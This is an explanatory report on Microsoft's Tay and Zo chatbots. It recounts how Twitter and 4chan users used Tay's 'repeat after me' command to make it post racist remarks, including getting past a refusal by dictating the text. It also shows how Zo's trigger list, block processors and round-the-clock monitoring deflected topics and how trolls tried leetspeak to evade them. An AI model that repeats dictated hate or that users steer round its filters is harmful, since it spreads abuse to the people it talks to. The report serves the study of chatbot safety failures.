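# From Tay to Zo: how Microsoft replaced a corrupted chatbot with one that avoided topics

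## What Tay and Zo were

Tay and Zo were English-language chatbots that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay appeared on Twitter on 23 March, and Microsoft took it offline after about sixteen hours because users had got it to post racist and sexually explicit remarks. Zo followed late that year and ran until 2019. It chatted in a similarly casual way but deflected messages about politics, religion and a number of other subjects.

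### The XiaoIce family

The story starts in China. In May 2014 Microsoft launched XiaoIce (the name means "Little Ice"), which its makers describe as a companion with which people form a lasting emotional bond. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, the company later brought it to four more countries, with a new name and a new personality for each market. Counting Tay, the family had five members:

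| Chatbot | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | China | from 2014 |
| Rinna | Japan, and also Indonesia | from 2015 |
| Tay | United States | March 2016 |
| Zo | North America | 2016 to 2019 |
| Ruuh | India | 2017 to 2019 |

Tay may not fully belong in that table. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), an account of Zo from inside the project, lists only four "siblings" on the same technology: XiaoIce, Rinna, Zo and Ruuh. It says Tay repeated what users said and elaborated on it, and compares Tay to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by repeating people's own statements back to them. Microsoft's own account linked Tay more closely to the siblings. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, published an apology two days after Tay's launch, and PCWorld reported from it that Tay was an outgrowth of XiaoIce.

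Both descriptions could be right, since a program can inherit much from a predecessor and still form its replies differently. Microsoft disclosed too little to settle the matter. On launch day, Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, could report only that the company had mined "relevant public data" and added material from a writing staff that included improvisational comedians. Zo was probably not just Tay with a filter attached, so a difference in their behavior does not by itself measure the filter's effect.

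### What they were for

Microsoft built these chatbots for extended conversation rather than for looking things up or running errands. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) contrasts social chatbots with assistants like Apple's Siri and Microsoft's own Cortana. An assistant should finish the task and end the conversation as fast as it can, while a social chatbot offers opinions and brings up new topics to keep the conversation going. Its makers therefore judge it by the average number of turns in a session. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 23 for XiaoIce, while Brinkman and Grudin put a typical session at one to three exchanges with an assistant and three to seven with a customer-service bot.

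That purpose makes the safety problem harder. A bot that takes pizza orders can avoid politics and still be just as useful. But people use a social chatbot because it will talk about almost anything, so each subject its makers block gives them less reason to use it.

XiaoIce succeeded in China. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with it every day, often after a break-up or the loss of a job. By March 2016 Microsoft put the number of users at 40 million, and Vanian reported that 15 million of them were on the social network Weibo. Zhou and colleagues later gave a figure of 660 million, but that counted everyone who had ever subscribed. These are all Microsoft's own figures, and they are better evidence that XiaoIce was very popular than of exactly how many people used it.

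For the messaging app WeChat, Microsoft's team gave XiaoIce a personality suited to the people least likely to abuse it. The team analysed the conversations of millions of people and marked as "desired" those users whose chats were free of swearing, bullying and improper requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the team gave XiaoIce the character of a reliable, affectionate 18-year-old girl.

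Tay was Microsoft's attempt to repeat this success in the United States. In his apology, Lee said XiaoIce had gone so well that Microsoft wondered whether a similar chatbot would appeal to people in a very different culture. The company aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes Tay's website, which explained that this group were "the dominant users of mobile social chat services in the U.S." The site described Tay as a research experiment in conversational understanding, meant to entertain people with "casual and playful conversation", and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

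Two years of XiaoIce were good evidence that many young people enjoy this kind of chat, but much weaker evidence about how American Twitter users would treat a chatbot that learned from them.

Zo had the same general aim as Tay. In *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016), a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was using Zo to improve the conversational abilities of its AI platform. Brinkman and Grudin write that Zo was also meant to entertain, and to help find out why different kinds of people talk to such a program and how to keep them talking. Microsoft presented Zo as a quirky, hip 21-year-old woman. More than a million people used it, and some conversations lasted for hours.

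Brinkman and Grudin's team learned in unusual detail what Zo's users wanted by reading the complete chat logs of 2,000 anonymised users. At least three judges read each log and assigned the user a main motive. About a quarter had tried Zo briefly and left. Among the rest, the largest group, 31 percent, just wanted to talk. Another 12 percent came mainly for games, sums, weather reports and other features the team called skills. They averaged only seven or eight exchanges a session, against almost eighteen for those who wanted to talk. Only 9 percent sought companionship, but they came back most often. The team chose its sample to cover a spread of platforms and behaviours, so the percentages are only a rough guide to all Zo users. Still, they suggest that users took Zo for what Microsoft meant it to be. About 16 percent, however, were trolls, who tried to trick Zo into saying something offensive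 to embarrass Microsoft.

### How such a chatbot finds its words, and how a filter errs

Tay, Zo and their related chatbots belonged to a generation that, according to Brinkman and Grudin, used machine learning and advanced language processing but no large language model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text and composes each reply from scratch, a word or part of a word at a time.

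Zo was mainly a retrieval-based chatbot. Such a program answers a message by finding a similar one in a store of past exchanges and returning the reply it got. Zo's engineers had collected more than 80 million pairs of statement and response from public discussion forums, and Zo searched them much as a search engine searches web pages. If a user types "hello, how are you", the program looks for the same or nearly the same greeting and ranks the replies that people once gave to it. If "tired, need coffee" ranks first, the program sends that reply. It sounds human because a person wrote it, but it gives no information about the program, which has never been tired.

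XiaoIce used the same method, but its designers added two fallbacks. When the store held nothing suitable, a neural network, small by later standards, could compose a reply word by word. When both methods failed, XiaoIce used lines written by staff. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2018 that 70 percent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own earlier conversations with users.

A store filled from the open internet contains plenty that a company would not want its chatbot to repeat. Zo's makers dealt with part of this problem by using a trigger list of words, phrases and patterns. If a message contains any of them, the program blocks it and does not look for a reply in the usual way. For example, if "weed" is on the list, the message "do you smoke weed" is blocked. Zo's list grew to more than 100,000 entries.

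After a block, the user gets a canned response, a reply that staff wrote in advance. Vanian reports one from Zo's first days. When somebody asked about Donald Trump, then president-elect, Zo answered, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." The same reply would have fit a friendly or hostile question about any other politician, since nothing in it depends on what the user said.

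A filter like this can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless message that the filter blocks. The word "sausage" caused problems for Zo's team because it has both an innocent and an obscene use, so a filter that matched the word alone would block someone talking about breakfast. "Shoot" and "bang" caused the same problem. A false negative is a harmful message or reply that the filter lets through. Some of Zo's users tried to cause false negatives with leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols. A list that contains "weed" but not "w33d" will miss the second spelling, even though any reader would understand it.

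When a filter simply matches words, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Staff can catch more abuse by adding words to the list, but the filter will then block more innocent remarks. If they remove "sausage" so that people can talk about breakfast, the filter will also let obscene uses through. To reduce both kinds of error, it has to take account of the words around the trigger. Brinkman and Grudin report that ambiguous words pushed the Zo team towards more elaborate analysis of context.

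### From launch to closure

- **23 March 2016.** Microsoft launches Tay on Twitter and on two messaging apps, GroupMe and Kik. About sixteen hours later it takes Tay offline.
- **25 March 2016.** Lee apologises. He writes that Tay will return only when Microsoft is confident that it can better anticipate malicious intent.
- **30 March 2016.** During a test Microsoft puts Tay back on Twitter by accident, and soon withdraws it again.
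- **October 2016.** Zo launches, by Brinkman and Grudin's account.
- **5 December 2016.** The press reports that Microsoft is testing Zo on Kik.
- **March 2019.** Zo stops posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook on the 1st, and stops chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik on the 7th.
- **19 July 2019.** Microsoft ends Zo on Facebook and on Samsung phones on the AT&T network.
- **7 September 2019.** Microsoft closes Zo on GroupMe, its last platform.

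The sources disagree about when Zo began and ended. Brinkman and Grudin, who had access to the logs, date the launch to October 2016, while news reports treat Zo as new in December. Microsoft may have run a quiet trial before journalists noticed, but that is only a guess. Brinkman and Grudin write that Zo chatted until "early 2019", which fits the March closures, but people could still talk to it on Facebook until July and on GroupMe until September. They write that Zo ended because running it and fending off hostile users was expensive, and Microsoft never found a source of revenue to offset the costs.

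Microsoft never brought Tay back permanently, despite Lee's conditional promise. Between six and nine months after taking Tay down, it released Zo, a public chatbot with much the same job of entertaining people through conversation. What did Microsoft change between the two, and what did it keep?

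## How users made Tay abusive in sixteen hours

Some of the Twitter users who are usually said to have taught Tay to be racist simply dictated racist sentences, which Tay then posted. Tay also produced offensive posts without dictation, and it is much harder to tell where those words came from or whether Tay had learned them that day. The difference matters for what Microsoft did next, because a fix that stops dictation may not stop a chatbot from learning offensive language from users.

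### Dictated posts

Users could make Tay post any text from its own account by tweeting "repeat after me" to it, followed by the text. Neff and Nagy (2016) report in *Talking to Bots* that Tay complied even when someone asked it to repeat the "fourteen words", a white supremacist slogan.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, used tweets and message-board posts to work out how the "repeat after me" trick spread. According to his account on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on launch day on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Its users, who like to provoke people, sent Tay abuse more or less at random for nearly six hours. They got plenty of laughs, but Thomas saw no sign that they had changed Tay. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered the trick by chance. Five minutes later someone posted instructions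 on /pol/, with an example to show that they worked.

Thomas first wrote that the dictated text also entered Tay's language system and turned up in later conversations. He withdrew the claim after looking for cases and finding none. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text once, straight after the request, and users then spread screenshots of the result. The screenshots are poor evidence because a dictated sentence looks like Tay's own if the request is left out. Business Insider had reported that users dictated only some of the offensive posts. Thomas could not confirm that the rest were undictated, because the screenshots seemed to come from the trolls themselves.

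Dictation is the best-documented part of the failure because the original threads publicly showed the request and the result together. It is less clear why Tay repeated what users dictated. Thomas thought that "repeat after me" was a rule left over from early development, which Microsoft should have found and removed before launch. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* quotes a later post in which he attributed the rule to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that answers by fixed patterns, or to a similar library. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) also calls repetition a built-in function. Some reporters at the time did not rule out that Tay had learned the behavior from its users.

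A built-in rule is the more likely explanation, because Tay repeated new sentences on request, and a chatbot that searches a store of old replies has no ordinary way to do that. But Thomas admitted that he had no access to the code, and Microsoft never gave its own explanation. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, credits the company with discovering the phrase, but Peter Lee's apology for Microsoft, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), does not mention it. Lee wrote only of "a vulnerability in Tay" and "a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) noted that Lee did not elaborate.

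### Replies that nobody dictated

When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." The Future of Life Institute (2016) lists the denial among the offensive remarks Tay made on its first day.

Tay could have denied the Holocaust without having any stored text about it. Neff and Nagy describe Tay as searching a store of past conversations, as XiaoIce did. Suppose that in one of those conversations, about a celebrity rumour, one person asked "did that really happen?" and the other replied "it was made up". If the program matched the user's question to that exchange, it would deny the Holocaust by accident. The reply could also have come from an actual Holocaust denier, either in the public data that Microsoft started with or among that day's users. Someone who saw only Tay's reply could not tell which of these had happened.

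Another reply that no user dictated is better documented. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." Thomas recovered the thread from Google's cache, and it contains no "repeat after me" before the reply. He thought Tay had combined related subjects from a large body of text into a nonsensical sentence. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have used the same sentence pattern with Jesus in place of Hitler.

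This post is weak evidence that Tay was repeating language trolls had taught it, though IEEE Spectrum uses it as its example of that. Arguments about Hitler and atheism were common online long before Tay, so a program built from public data could have linked them without help from 4chan. Thomas's reading needs fewer assumptions, although he could not test it either.

Journalists also received offensive replies directly. MIT Technology Review reports that Tay answered the magazine's writer with an obscene remark about the singer Taylor Swift. So some of the evidence for Tay's abusiveness comes from journalists, not just from pictures that trolls chose to share.

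### What Tay learned from its users

Microsoft had promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and many journalists inferred from this that Tay had absorbed the abuse. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* says users fed Tay hateful language until it began using such language unprompted. Reason (2016) likewise says Tay drew on racist remarks when it answered other people.

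They may be right, but "learning" can mean several things. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, Tay adapted to each user's language and built a "simple profile" that included details such as a nickname, a favourite food and a zip code. That kind of learning affects only that user's conversations. The same report says that Microsoft kept anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service. This might affect everyone, but perhaps only after engineers had worked on the data. For one user's abuse to reach a stranger on the same day, Tay had to add new messages almost immediately to a store it used for everybody.

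Microsoft's first public statement suggests a connection. Snopes quotes the company as calling Tay a machine learning project and explaining, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Microsoft admitted this only in general terms and did not identify a single post that Tay learned from a user. A convincing case would require tracing a phrase from one person's message to Tay's reply to somebody else. Thomas searched for dictated phrases that had reappeared this way and found none, but he was searching from outside the company, and Microsoft had already deleted many posts.

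Chatbots can go wrong like this. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He read the logs and found that the bot had learned its anti-Asian remarks from one particularly vicious user. He left it running, and after some months it was much less racist but still said something offensive from time to time. Same-day learning plausibly made Tay worse, but we can't tell by how much without a similar look at its logs.

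### The filters Tay already had

Microsoft took precautions before releasing Tay. Lee wrote that the company had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Unnamed sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. Hobson adds that, according to Microsoft, the team had also cleaned and filtered the public data it used to build Tay.

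Tay already avoided certain subjects, deflecting every message about them, whatever the message said. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Tay had prepared responses about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. These were safe, canned responses like those Zo later gave about politics.

XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, also avoided topics. In November 2016, shortly before the press noticed Zo, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had confirmed that XiaoIce filtered certain subjects. The company did not say whether these included politically sensitive ones, but reporters had received evasive answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre and even about Donald Trump. When a message included the words "topple the Communist Party", XiaoIce replied that it would be stupid to answer, because the user would take a screengrab.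 These reports show that Microsoft had used the method in another chatbot before Zo became widely known, but they came after Tay's failure and so do not show what XiaoIce avoided in March.

Accounts differ on which subjects Tay's filters covered. Sinders (2016) says in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that Microsoft had written special responses about Garner but none about domestic violence, rape or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Thomas, however, inferred that Tay had a rule against trolling about Gamergate, because it had given several people almost identical replies condemning Gamergate and saying that all genders were equal. Both could be right if staff added the rule during the day, after users had begun to raise the subject.

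An exchange reported by BuzzFeed News explains much of why Tay's filters failed. A user tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, and Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then told Tay to "repeat after me" and dictated the remark, which Tay repeated. The safeguard that produced the refusal evidently either did not apply to repeated text or did not recognise what the user dictated, so adding many more subjects to the filters would not have closed the gap.

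A filter that checked Tay's replies for bad words would have missed its Holocaust denial, because the words "it was made up" are offensive only as an answer to a question about the Holocaust. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar proposed filtering the user's message instead. According to MIT Technology Review, he suggested that Tay could refuse to respond to words like "Holocaust" or "genocide", or give a canned reply that it knew nothing about them. This would have prevented the denial, but a pupil who asked when the Holocaust took place would also have got no answer.

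Users also got offensive posts by sending Tay pictures. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and post a comment over it, and BuzzFeed News describes users abusing this feature with a picture of Hitler. A word filter can't detect Hitler in a photograph sent without his name.

A rule about a subject can miss abuse related to it. Tay called Zoë Quinn, a game developer and prominent target of Gamergate, a "stupid whore". Even if the Gamergate rule was already in place, a filter looking for the campaign's name would not have stopped an insult that left it out. A vulgarity filter would have been more likely to catch the insult, since "whore" is a common vulgar word.

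### Withdrawal, apology and return

New America reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in sixteen hours, an average of about a hundred a minute. IEEE Spectrum puts the total at more than 95,000, while Neff and Nagy counted roughly 93,000 on the account at the end of April. Deletions may explain the lower count, but nobody has published how many posts Microsoft removed or what share of all Tay's posts was offensive.

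Late on launch day, Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx", and Microsoft took it offline. The company deleted many of the worst posts. This was reasonable for the sake of the people Tay had insulted, but it also removed much of the evidence an outsider would need to tell which posts users had dictated.

Microsoft's explanation changed quickly. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) had included the company's statement about learning by 24 March. The same day, eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quoted a spokesperson who blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In his apology on 25 March, Lee described the effort as a "coordinated attack" on a specific vulnerability. He said Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the posts, took "full responsibility" for not having foreseen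 the attack, and was working to fix the vulnerability.

Tay briefly returned five days later. Microsoft said it had put Tay online inadvertently during testing, and the Prindle Institute also calls the return accidental. Neff and Nagy write only that Microsoft reactivated the account. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, however, makes the return sound like the release of a repaired version, saying engineers had by then managed to stop Tay from making racist and sexist remarks.

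These accounts need not conflict, since the team may have been testing a repaired Tay and published it by mistake. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck, repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The posts included Tay's own username, so they flooded its followers' feeds until Microsoft took it down again. Microsoft's claim that the release was a mistake is believable, because the company would probably have noticed such a fault before a planned relaunch. The student newspaper may still be right that the team had added new filters. Filters that covered little besides race and sex might have let drug jokes through, but a few posts are not enough to show that this happened.

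### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Microsoft called the abuse a coordinated attack. Reason was sceptical, and quoted a Twitter user who said that people need no coordination to post silly things at a chatbot. Thomas's timeline partly supports both views. Hours of unorganised abuse seem to have achieved little, and the worst posts came after people on a message board began to share a three-word phrase for prompting them. But sharing a phrase takes very little organisation, and this one worked just as well for someone acting alone.

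A coordinated attack can still be easy to foresee. Twitter had a well-known harassment problem, and Sinders called it a design flaw to put a bot there that could be taught racism. Quinn argued that designers should always ask "how could this be used to hurt someone". Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, thought Microsoft should have known better because the established state of the art was higher, but gave it credit for owning up to the mistake.

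Three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), make the most developed version of this criticism in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that developers cannot know in advance how such software will behave, so they should expect surprises and limit the harm beforehand. The three had written in 2008 that ignorance of a program's eventual behaviour does not excuse the people who release it. They think Microsoft should have started with volunteers, controlled what those volunteers could say to Tay and observed how it changed. They also think a university ethics board would probably have objected to Microsoft's experiment.

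Lee wrote in his apology that nobody can fully predict how people will misuse such a system "without learning from mistakes", and that developers must often work with many people in public. This is true of some failures, since volunteers who know that a company is watching them will probably try fewer nasty things than 4chan users will. His argument is much less persuasive about "repeat after me", which a tester could have found in minutes by typing the phrase.

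That also weakens Miller and colleagues' argument that Tay's failure was typical of learning software. If the best-documented abuse came from a fixed rule, learning contributed little to it. Thomas's complaint about poor quality control fits that abuse better. It also reflects worse on Microsoft, which could have found the problem before release because a fixed rule behaves the same way then as it does afterward.

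Neff and Nagy studied 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the ugly side of humanity, and others saw it as a threat and a sign that technology was out of control. Neff and Nagy argue that both views are too simple. They use the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that arises from people and a program together, and they point out that functionally similar code worked well on China's less public social networks. They acknowledge that the tweets show how people understood Tay rather than how it worked inside.

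### Putting a person in between

Several critics wanted a person to screen Tay's posts before they became public. Ingram reports Azhar's view that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days. Miller and colleagues call human monitoring in the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard. They claim that it would have kept every offensive post from the public, and that the attackers would probably have concluded that Tay was immune because they couldn't see whether they had succeeded.

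To keep offensive posts from appearing, staff would have had to check every post before it went out, since someone watching the feed sees a post only when everyone else does. If Tay posted a hundred times a minute and each post took ten seconds to review, Microsoft would have needed about seventeen reviewers at any one time, and more at busy hours. It could have afforded them for a day or two, or let Tay talk to fewer people, but it could not easily have run a chatbot for millions this way.

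Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, described a less laborious safeguard in which a person must approve anything users teach a bot before the bot keeps it for use with everyone. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *TayTweets with Trolls* similarly proposes that people tag conversations as fit or unfit for the bot to learn from. Staff then have to read only what the bot would keep, and they can take their time while the bot goes on chatting.

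This kind of approval would have blocked whatever Tay learned from abusive users that day. It would not have stopped users from dictating posts, because Tay could repeat text without storing it. Nor would it have stopped Tay from accidentally denying the Holocaust in a reply built from harmless material it had already stored. Microsoft would have had to remove the repeat command to prevent the dictated posts, and check each reply together with the message it answered to prevent the accidental denial.

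## How Zo recognised and deflected forbidden topics

Zo's designers put their main safeguard ahead of the search for a reply, in a step that classified each incoming message.

Most of what outsiders know about how Zo handled forbidden topics comes from Brinkman and Grudin. They finished most of their analysis by the end of 2018, but management postponed publication and the paper appeared about five years later. They knew the system from the inside and call its design "byzantine". They wrote mainly about why people talked to Zo, and they published neither the trigger list nor the code, so nobody outside Microsoft can test their description.

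### The store of replies

Microsoft built Zo from XiaoIce's technology, which added machine learning and hand-made rules to the company's search engine, Bing. Zo's index of replies held 80 million forum exchanges. The engineers removed personal information from them and paraphrased the text to hide its origin, so Zo might send a reworded version of something a person had once written.

Because the replies came from many different people, Zo could say it adored a singer and later in the same conversation say it hated them. It kept almost no record of earlier messages, though it could store a few keywords, such as names and colours, and add them to later searches. People still had very long conversations with it. Microsoft reported one of 1,229 turns that lasted nearly ten hours.

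### How Zo sorted messages

Each message went to one of four kinds of processor, which are parts of the program that each handle one sort of message:

- Chat processors handled ordinary conversation, using machine learning to retrieve or generate a reply.
- Block processors detected problematic messages and answered with canned responses meant to change the subject. If a user set them off repeatedly, they imposed a timeout, a period in which Zo did not answer.
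- Editorial processors recognised common, harmless questions such as "how old are you?" and answered with lines that fitted Zo's character.
- Skills processors ran games and other structured activities. The team released a new one every week and used social media to tell people which phrases would start it.

Brinkman and Grudin write that an "initial classification" chose the processor, but they don't explain how it worked or what happened when a message fitted two categories, such as a request to play a song game that also mentioned a politician. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* reports that, in periodic conversations over more than a year, flagged content always determined Zo's reply, whatever surrounded it. The block processors therefore probably took priority.

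The trigger checks may not have run first, however. Microsoft's *Video Abstract*, a short description of a Zo demonstration, says Zo's machine-learning techniques worked "in sequence and in parallel". Zo might therefore have prepared an ordinary reply while checking for triggers, then discarded it if it found one. The user would have seen the same deflection either way.

### Two messages, step by step

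The initial classification sends an ordinary message such as "hello, how are you" to a chat processor, which searches the index. A machine-learning model customised for Zo then ranks the resulting pairs. Brinkman and Grudin do not say what the model favoured. A good match with the user's greeting was presumably not enough, since thousands of forum users must have answered the same greeting in different ways.

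A user might have asked Zo, "did you watch the debate? who won, trump or clinton?" Quartz reports that the name of any prominent American politician worked as a trigger, so this message should have set off at least one. The message is invented, but journalists recorded all the replies quoted or described here.

1. The initial classification finds a politician's name and sends the message to a block processor.
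2. The block processor returns a canned response. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016) repeats the early one about people saying awful things when they talk politics.
3. If the user asks again, another canned response follows, such as "For the last time, pls stop talking politics..its getting super old".
4. If the user still persists, Zo leaves the conversation, for instance with "like im better than u bye".

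The index might well have held a harmless answer to this question, such as "i fell asleep halfway through". Zo could not use it, because the block depended on the user's message, not on the reply Zo would have sent. The block processor only had to find a name, not work out what the user was asking about the two candidates.

### The trigger list

The list had more than 100,000 entries in over a dozen general categories. Brinkman and Grudin don't name the categories, though they mention politics, sexuality, drugs, violence and religion as problematic subjects.

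The list was long partly because people can write the same word in many ways. Grudin (2023) writes in *ChatGPT and Chat History* that the team kept adding words and phrases insulting to one group or another, along with thinly disguised variants and words that sound alike. If users can write "weed" with "vv" for the "w", "3" for either "e", and "cl" for the "d", each of the four letters has two forms, so the word has sixteen spellings. The 100,000 entries therefore probably covered far fewer than 100,000 ideas.

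Longer lists did not help with ambiguous words such as "shoot", so the team developed parsers, programs that analyse how the words in a message fit together. Brinkman and Grudin give "Do you shoot up heroin?" as a typical troll's question. The paper does not describe the actual rules, but a rule could, for example, block "shoot" when it is followed by "up" and the name of a drug, and allow "shoot me a text".

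Brinkman and Grudin call the team's increasingly sophisticated methods for finding problematic phrases and intentions "non-ML", meaning without machine learning, so engineers presumably wrote the rules by hand. But Grudin, in his own article, says the team also used machine-learning filters, and a Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that the company combined machine learning, "semantic models", rules and "real-time human injection". The accounts are compatible if Zo used both kinds of filter. The team certainly trained models to detect explicit photographs after it let users send pictures, but it is unclear how much it used trained models to check text.

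### Deflections and timeouts

A deflection was supposed to get the user talking about something else. Zo's character helped it do this in a way that a bank's chatbot hardly could. Grudin points out that people don't expect a breezy young woman to know everything, so Zo could respond to a question it couldn't answer with "How do you like my yellow hat?"

To impose a timeout, Zo must have counted blocks, or at least remembered that there had been some, even though it forgot nearly everything a user said. Neither Brinkman and Grudin nor Quartz reports how many blocks led to a timeout or how long one lasted. When Zo left the conversation in Quartz's tests, it may have been starting a timeout.

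Timeouts did little to calm the angriest users, most of whom got angrier and kept cursing whether or not Zo replied. Users who wanted sexual conversation often took deflections as part of the game. They treated Zo as a "tsundere", a Japanese term for a character who is cold at first and gradually warms to someone.

These two groups, together with users who treated Zo as a girlfriend, had the highest rates of blocked messages. Trolls had lower rates because they were trying to avoid the filter. Sexual messages and insults therefore probably made up much of what the block processors caught, although journalists wrote mostly about Zo's avoidance of politics and religion.

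The team let Zo discuss some sensitive subjects. For depression, body image, menstruation and suicidal thoughts, it built a feature that mixed prepared lines with open conversation. Brinkman and Grudin also write that Zo could answer the same flirtatious remark differently depending on who seemed to be making it. Someone practising English would get a beginner's English conversation, a probable teenager would get a friendly or mildly romantic one, and an older person who wanted explicit talk would get a timeout. They write that Zo "could" estimate age and respond this way, so it is unclear whether it normally did.

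The team could therefore build a more careful response than a deflection when it thought a subject deserved the work. It may have judged that answering a vulnerable teenager about depression was more important than giving Zo's opinion of a senator. That would be a reasonable priority, but Brinkman and Grudin do not explain how the team decided which subjects to avoid.

### Removing replies from the store

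Besides blocking messages, the team pruned the index by removing stored pairs, partly to make Zo's character more consistent. Editorial staff chose a few lasting preferences, such as Zo's favourite foods and music. The team then deleted pairs that contradicted these preferences and gave more weight to pairs that supported them. It also pruned unwanted material on politics, sexuality, drugs, violence and religion.

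Blocking and pruning prevent different failures. If a user asks "who ruined this town?" and the index contains a reply that blames an ethnic group, blocking may not help, because the question may contain no trigger. Pruning helps if staff have already found and deleted the pair. If Tay denied the Holocaust by accident, with a reply that was harmless in its original conversation, a trigger on "Holocaust" would have prevented it. Pruning would not have, because staff would have had no reason to delete that reply.

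Pruning restricts the user less, because Zo can still look for another answer, but it is much harder to do thoroughly. Checking 80 million pairs at ten seconds each would take one person about 220,000 hours, or more than a hundred working years. The team must have relied on automatic searches to find most of the pairs it deleted, and a search for offensive words would miss a reply that is offensive only in context. Microsoft had also filtered the data behind Tay. For Zo, the team pruned the data repeatedly.

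### The people who ran the filter

Keeping Zo away from forbidden topics took constant human work. Editorial staff decided on Zo's personality and contributed the prepared replies. Other employees monitored conversations in near real time and, according to Grudin, around the clock. Some team members joined 4chan and similar communities to learn what trolls were planning and prepare countermeasures.

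Grudin gives a total of 100 million exchanges over about two and a half years, an average of roughly 76 a minute. Reading them all, at ten seconds each, would have required about thirteen people at any moment, day and night. The monitors instead used word clouds, which display the most common words in the largest type, to notice when an unusual word was suddenly spreading. They could then look at the conversations behind it. Users had agreed to have their chats recorded, and the analysts who read the logs could not see who the users were.

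When the monitors found a new problem, the team added a trigger or wrote another countermeasure. Brinkman and Grudin report that analysts often saw a problematic term become popular and then decline after the team acted. The decline suggests the countermeasures worked, although some trolls may simply have lost interest.

Critics had wanted a person to approve each of Tay's posts before anyone saw it. Zo's monitors, by contrast, often learned of a bad reply only after a user had received it, though they could then stop the next one.

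Many users believed that people were secretly typing some of Zo's answers, but Brinkman and Grudin say this was not the case. The "real-time human injection" that the spokesperson mentioned to Quartz therefore probably meant that staff changed rules and prepared replies while Zo was running.

Brinkman and Grudin call the safeguards "extremely costly" and say the work affected employees' mental health, but they do not publish a budget or staff numbers. Most of the expense was in keeping the trigger list up to date; checking a message against it takes a computer almost no time.

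### What changed from Tay

Microsoft changed several things at once between the two chatbots. The table marks how well the evidence supports each entry.

| | Tay | Zo |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and audience | Public posts on Twitter, also GroupMe and Kik; for Americans aged 18 to 24 (documented) | Kik by invitation at first, later other services; for people who wanted casual chat (documented) |
| Repetition | Repeated any text on request (documented) | No working "repeat after me" command (inferred) |
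| Learning across users | Whether one user's messages changed replies to others the same day (unknown) | No immediate effect of one user on others (inferred) |
| Filtering | Some filters and prepared replies (documented) | Block processors, more than 100,000 triggers and repeated pruning (documented) |
| Monitoring | Whether staff watched conversations continuously (unknown) | Around the clock (documented) |

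ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* says that Microsoft restricted invitations to people with Kik accounts to prevent abuse. This was a modest precaution, since Microsoft soon reported that Zo had talked to more than 100,000 people. The move away from Twitter probably mattered more at first. Tay could insult someone publicly on Twitter, but a bad reply on Kik normally reached only the people in that chat unless someone shared a screenshot.

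Microsoft probably removed the "repeat after me" command, although no source says so directly. Hundreds of trolls later spent six days trying to make Zo say offensive things. They would hardly have spent that long if the command had still worked.

The evidence about learning is less clear. Reason quotes one of Tay's developers as saying that Tay got smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you", which could just mean that it adapted to each person. Microsoft also said that Zo learned from human interactions, and ITPro took this to mean that it learned the same way Tay had. But Brinkman and Grudin say that users who came back, some of them daily, to break Zo down and "train" it couldn't really affect it. A spokesperson told Quartz that the team methodically introduced what it learned. Most likely, engineers used the conversations to improve Zo later, and no user could immediately change it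 for everyone.

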